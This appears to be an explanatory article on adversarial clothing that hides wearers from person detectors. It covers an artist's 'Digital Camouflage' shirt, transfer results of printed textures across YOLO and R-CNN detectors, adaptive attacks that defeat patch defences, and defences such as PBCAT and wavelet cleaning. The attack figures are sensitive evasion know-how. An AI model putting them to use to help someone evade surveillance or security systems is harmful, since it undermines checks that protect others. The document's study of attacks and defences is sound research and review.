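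In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) calls the pattern "almost hypnotic" and says he trained it himself using the open-source code of the 2022 repeating texture. He presents the shirt as a visible signal that not everyone consents to machines reading them, and says it is neither a tool for evading the police nor a promise of anonymity. In *Künstler verwirrt KI-Überwachung mit Hypnose-Shirt*, Reuter (2026) reports that the artist cares less about the trick than about criticising an invasive and opaque technology.

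A natural look would defeat this purpose, because passers-by would see nothing to ask about. The 2022 texture's ratings of about 1.7 therefore don't count against Weckert's shirt. They may not apply to it anyway, since a bold print that looks absurd on a T-shirt can look fairly normal on a loose summer shirt. Nobody seems to have asked viewers how natural Weckert's version looks.

Publicity can make even an ordinary-looking print recognisable. Weckert sells the shirt for about 88 US dollars, and several news outlets have published pictures of it, so anyone who has seen them can identify the print on the street. The same would happen to any adversarial fabric that a shop sold by the metre, because every customer would wear the same tile. This helps a protester, but someone who wants to go unrecognised would need a new pattern each time an old one became known.

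The evidence that the shirt fools a detector is thin. In 404 Media's *This Digital Camouflage Shirt Confuses AI Powered Surveillance Cameras*, a reporter writes that the box marked "person" disappeared whenever he held the shirt in front of himself and returned when he took it away. The test involved one detector and a shirt held flat, with no success rate and no ordinary shirt as a control. Weckert's own demonstrations use YOLO, the family of detectors he trained against, and he labels some of the images on his website as AI-generated.

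Press coverage has sometimes claimed more than the artist does. Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* describes the shirt as one "that cannot be detected using AI video systems". But Weckert says that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting, and that no outsider can check how the system at Kottbusser Tor would react.

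## Other detectors and defences

Weckert's caution about unknown systems applies to adversarial clothing in general. A pattern that hides its wearer from one detector may have no effect on another.

Hu and colleagues tested this in 2022 with four versions of their T-shirt, each optimised against a different detector. They ran six detectors on 192 frames of people turning round in each shirt. Mask R-CNN is a version of Faster R-CNN that also traces the outline of each object, and Cascade Mask R-CNN refines its boxes in several steps. RetinaNet is a one-stage detector. Each column of the table gives the mASR of one shirt, named after the detector it was optimised against.

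| Detector | YOLOv2 shirt | YOLOv3 shirt | Faster R-CNN shirt | Mask R-CNN shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.743 | 0.518 | 0.617 | 0.547 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.526 | 0.701 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.930 | 0.873 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.848 | 0.855 |
| RetinaNet | 0.182 | 0.453 | 0.900 | 0.838 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.695 | 0.575 |

The zeros are exact, because a single miss in the 1,728 checks behind each figure (192 at each of nine thresholds) would have given 0.001. Faster R-CNN therefore found the wearer of the YOLOv2 shirt in every frame, even when only boxes with a confidence above 0.9 counted.

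The shirts optimised against Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN transferred much better than the two YOLO shirts, and Hu and colleagues don't explain why. RetinaNet usually has the same kind of backbone (the part of a network that extracts visual features) as Faster R-CNN, so a shared backbone may matter more than whether a detector works in one stage or two. That would not explain why these shirts also worked fairly well on YOLOv2. Some of the high scores may also be due to misplaced boxes.

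A wearer who doesn't know which detector is in use can compare the shirts by their average or worst score. The Faster R-CNN shirt has the best average over the six detectors, 0.70, but drops to 0.237 on YOLOv3. The Mask R-CNN shirt averages 0.67, and its worst score is 0.359. The YOLOv2 shirt averages 0.24. These averages help only if the unknown detector resembles the six in the table, all of which date from 2019 or earlier. Hu and colleagues describe the transfer as "not very good" and suggest optimising against several detectors at once.

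### Detectors released after the texture

*VFACamou*, a 2026 attack designed for drone cameras, includes the repeating texture in a comparison on eight detectors. Two of them, YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, appeared after Hu and colleagues published the texture. The test is harder on the attacker than usual because a person box needs an IoU of only 0.1 to count as a detection.

A texture optimised against Faster R-CNN hid the simulated wearer from YOLOv8 in 39.4% of images and from YOLOv9 in 12.2%. A second texture, optimised against YOLOv8, hid the wearer from YOLOv8 in only 26.6% and from YOLOv9 in 0.2%. A white-box attack should not do worse than a transferred one, so the optimisation against YOLOv8 may have gone badly. YOLOv8 may also miss many of these figures whatever they wear. The comparison has no control in ordinary clothes to rule this out, and every earlier attack scored at least 24% on SSD,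 an older one-stage detector.

The IoU threshold again made a large difference on Faster R-CNN, where the texture's success rate was 12.1% at a threshold of 0.1 and 62.2% at 0.5. On YOLOv8, the success rate stayed between 26% and 29% at every threshold. Misplaced boxes therefore seem to be more of a weakness in Faster R-CNN than in the newer YOLO detectors.

Newer detectors can still be fooled. *VFACamou*'s own print, which is not a repeating tile, was optimised against Faster R-CNN and hid its wearer from YOLOv9 in 56.3% of images. Wang and colleagues tested detectors as recent as YOLOv13 (2025) and YOLO26 (2026), but only with their own print, AdvTiles. They tested the repeated version of the 2022 texture on YOLOv5.

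Using a different architecture does not protect a detector if the attacker knows which one it is. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, re-optimised the repeating texture against DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, and the detector's AP fell to 0.3 out of 100.

### Why patch defences struggle with whole garments

Many defences look for a patch in the image and remove it before the detector runs. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) suppresses areas where brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Jedi looks for areas of high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict, and paints over them. SAC and NAPGuard each train a separate network to recognise patches. Other defences work inside the detector, such as feature norm clipping (FNC), which limits the unusually strong internal signals that patches tend to cause.

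Removing a patch helps only if enough of the person remains for the detector to recognise. A patch 36 cm wide covers about 13% of a 170 by 60 cm bounding box. If the pattern covers a shirt and trousers, removing all of it would leave only the head, hands and shoes.

A defence can also remove a harmless print and cause the detector to miss the wearer. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dressed a virtual person in random colours. On these images, SAC lowered the AP of Faster R-CNN from 88.5 to 48.5 and that of FCOS, a one-stage detector, from 63.7 to 29.6, apparently because it misidentified much of the clothing as a patch.

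SAC and NAPGuard failed in the opposite way on four filmed outfits of real clothes. The attack success rate was the same as without a defence, so they evidently removed nothing the attack depended on. FNC lost its protection against larger patches, which shows that area alone can also defeat a defence.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it as well as the detector. Li and colleagues tested the repeating texture this way against ten defences that clean the image, filter internal signals or look for patches. Faster R-CNN's AP was 0.2 without a defence and between 0.0 and 6.0 with one.

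### One outfit against nine defences

Zhang and colleagues asked whether a single outfit could beat many defences. They optimised their fitted, non-repeating texture jointly against three versions of Faster R-CNN: one with no defence, one with FNC, and one adversarially trained on images that a program had altered to mislead it. They then filmed two people turning round in the finished clothes.

The undefended detector missed the wearers in 96.09% of frames (the abstract gives 96.06%). Across nine defended versions, the attack's success rate ranged from 64.84%, for adversarial training, to 98.44%, for FNC. Seven of the nine defences were not used in the optimisation. From the front, the attack succeeded in more than 80% of frames against every defence. The defences worked best when the wearer stood side-on.

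The result depends on the attacker anticipating adversarial training. Another outfit, optimised only against the undefended detector, succeeded against it in 96.09% of frames but against the adversarially trained detector in 5.47%.

Because the print was fitted to the garment, the test doesn't show that cloth sold by the metre could beat all nine defences. A program can assign different parts of a fitted print to different detectors, but a small tile has much less room for that. However, adaptive tests by Li and colleagues suggest that a repeating texture can beat most of these defences one at a time.

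### Training on patches and faint noise

Adversarial training solves two problems at once:

minimise over θ the mean of [ the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the detector's weights, x for a training image, y for the correct boxes and L for the detector's error. The inner step searches for the change δ to the image that causes the largest error, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that error. A common limit on δ is 4/255 of the brightness range for each pixel, or about 1.6%, which is nearly invisible.

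Training on faint noise that covers a whole photograph helps against adversarial clothing, even though such noise can't be printed on a shirt. With this training alone, Faster R-CNN had an AP of 30.5 against the repeating texture. When Li and colleagues doubled the side of the training patch, AP against the texture fell from 50.8 to 24.6. They suspect that a large, strong alteration destroys so much of the object that the detector has little left to learn from.

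Their method, patch-based composite adversarial training (PBCAT), instead combines strong changes in a small area with faint changes everywhere:

1. For each object in a training image, the program decides at random, with a probability of 50%, whether to add a patch.
2. It places the patch at a random point, usually near the centre of the object's box. With a fixed position, the detector could learn to work out the box from the patch.
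3. It divides the patch into 8 by 8 squares and keeps the 32 where the detector's error reacts most strongly to a change in the pixels.
4. Pixels in those squares may change by up to 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range. Every pixel in the image may also change by up to 4/255.
5. A single backward pass through the network shows how to adjust both the alteration and the weights. The program uses each batch of images eight times, so the alteration improves from one pass to the next.

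The full patch has twice the area of the standard attack patch, so the remaining half covers as much area as a standard patch but is spread over a larger part of the object. The training images contain 80 object classes and no adversarial clothing.

Li and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. Training on whole patches alone gave an AP of 1.6 against the repeating texture, and adding the faint noise raised it to 24.9. Choosing the most sensitive squares raised it to 63.3. Choosing half the squares at random gave only 14.2, so the choice of squares matters far more than spreading them out. The paper's main results list 60.2 for what appears to be the same full method, which suggests the scores are uncertain by a few points.

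PBCAT only slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary images of people. On the clean Inria photographs, a detector trained with PBCAT had an AP of 95.4, compared with 96.2 for a normally trained one. Li and colleagues list a slight loss of clean accuracy as a limitation, but give no clean score for the other 79 classes. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training on faint noise alone. The detector should run at its usual speed, since only its weights differ.

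The protection depends heavily on the detector. After PBCAT, DN-DETR's AP against the repeating texture was only 16.8. Li and colleagues didn't train any YOLO detectors, which many of the clothing attacks target, because PBCAT starts from an adversarially trained backbone and none was available for the YOLO family.

### Blurring the parts that stand out

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, add a step that cleans the image before detection. Adversarial prints usually have stronger contrast than their surroundings, so the program measures contrast at several scales and blurs the areas where it is unusually high. It uses the Haar wavelet transform, which starts with blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. If the top row of a block has the brightness values a and b, and the bottom row c and d, the program calculates

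left–right difference = (b + d − a − c) / 2

top–bottom difference = (c + d − a − b) / 2

diagonal difference = (a + d − b − c) / 2

The program calculates a block's strength as the square root of the sum of the squares of the three values. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a block with 0.2 on the left and 0.6 on the right has a strength of 0.4, and a block with 0.5 and 0.6 has a strength of 0.1. The program averages each strength with its neighbours and blurs places where the result exceeds 0.17. It then treats each block as one larger pixel and repeats the calculation twice, doubling the threshold each time because the values double too.

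The same print has finer detail in the image when the wearer is farther away, and cleaning at a coarse scale could blur a small figure completely. The detector therefore runs four times, on the original image and on versions cleaned at one, two and three scales. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then merges the boxes.

An attacker could respond with a low-contrast print, so Zhang and colleagues combine the cleaning with a detector trained on faint noise. They prove that if no pixel changes by more than ε, no difference at scale i can exceed 2^i × ε. They conclude from this that an attacker who keeps the differences small must also keep the pixel changes small, but that is the converse of what they proved, and it is false in general. For example, painting a striped shirt plain grey can change its pixels a lot, but the differences within the grey area are all zero.

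The experiments still support combining the two parts. An adaptive version of the cardboard patch, limited to a narrow range of brightness, lowered AP to 58.8 against cleaning alone but only to 92.7 against both parts. The next table compares the defences against a repeating texture optimised to defeat them. The last row comes from Zhang and colleagues and the others from Li and colleagues.

| Defence | Clean Inria photographs, Faster R-CNN | Repeating texture, Faster R-CNN | Repeating texture, FCOS |
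|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Training on faint noise | 95.9 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 60.2 | 55.1 |
| Wavelet cleaning and training on faint noise | 96.1 | 70.1 | 66.6 |

Zhang and colleagues leave PBCAT out of their main comparison, but the two papers' results seem comparable, since both tested the detector trained on faint noise alone and their scores for it differ by less than 1.5 points. Neither cleaning nor adversarial training is enough on its own. With cleaning but no adversarial training, Faster R-CNN's AP against the repeating texture was only 15.9.

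The defence did better on video. Zhang and colleagues ran it on 192 frames of people wearing the real 2022 clothes, which Hu and colleagues had optimised against an undefended Faster R-CNN. AP was 0.23 without a defence, 85.9 with cleaning alone, 99.0 with adversarial training alone and 100 with both. Even Jedi reached 80.4. The 2022 clothes are therefore easy to counter once a defender changes the detector, but their designers had no chance to adapt.

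The combined defence barely affects the clean score for people, but the average score across the COCO dataset's 80 classes fell from 0.374 to 0.349. Running the detector four times also raised processing time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds, so the same graphics card handles about 18 images a second instead of 44. That could matter to an operator with hundreds of cameras.

### The repeat as a giveaway

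The wavelet defence measures contrast but not repetition, which could be a separate clue. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, and a pattern that repeats exactly can contain only waves that fit a whole number of times into one tile. If a flat strip 128 pixels wide shows four copies of a 32-pixel tile, only every fourth frequency across the strip has any energy. In two dimensions, only one frequency in sixteen does. A program could look for the resulting isolated peaks in the spectrum.

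The peaks would be much less clear on a body. If the texture repeats every 16 cm, a chest 40 cm wide shows two and a half copies from the front, and a torso 25 cm deep shows about one and a half from the side. With so few copies, the peaks are broad and overlap. Foreshortening spreads them further, because the tile appears to repeat at different intervals across the picture. Folds interrupt the repetition altogether.

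Ordinary clothes produce the same signal, often more clearly, so regular peaks are evidence of printed cloth but not of an attack. A shirt with a pair of stripes every 4 cm repeats ten times across the same chest, so its peaks would be sharper than those of the adversarial texture. Most printed fabrics also repeat, as do brick walls and railings. An adversarial tile has more irregular shapes than a stripe, which should spread its energy over more peaks, but the same is true of a floral print.

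Zhang and colleagues tried a Fourier transform in place of wavelets. AP against the cardboard patch fell from 88.0 to 55.5, the same as with adversarial training alone. They attribute this to the fact that a Fourier transform doesn't record where in the image a frequency occurs. The test has little bearing on periodicity, because the cardboard patch doesn't repeat and the program didn't search for evenly spaced peaks.

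How much false alarms matter depends on what the system does with the signal. If it alerts a guard, striped shirts become a nuisance. If it only blurs the cloth before running the detector again, a mistake does little harm because the person's outline remains. Zhang and colleagues make this argument about conspicuous T-shirt prints in general. Their method also keeps the boxes from the original image, so blurring a harmless shirt shouldn't lose a wearer whom the detector had already found. SAC, which lost so many people in random colours, doesn't keep the original boxes.

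A periodicity test would also miss fitted prints such as AdvCaT. Repetition probably helps a defender more by making the cloth easy to reconstruct, since every metre carries the same tile and one clear photograph of a whole tile is enough. The defender could paste random crops of the reconstructed cloth onto training images, with toroidal cropping if necessary, and train the detector to find people who wear it.
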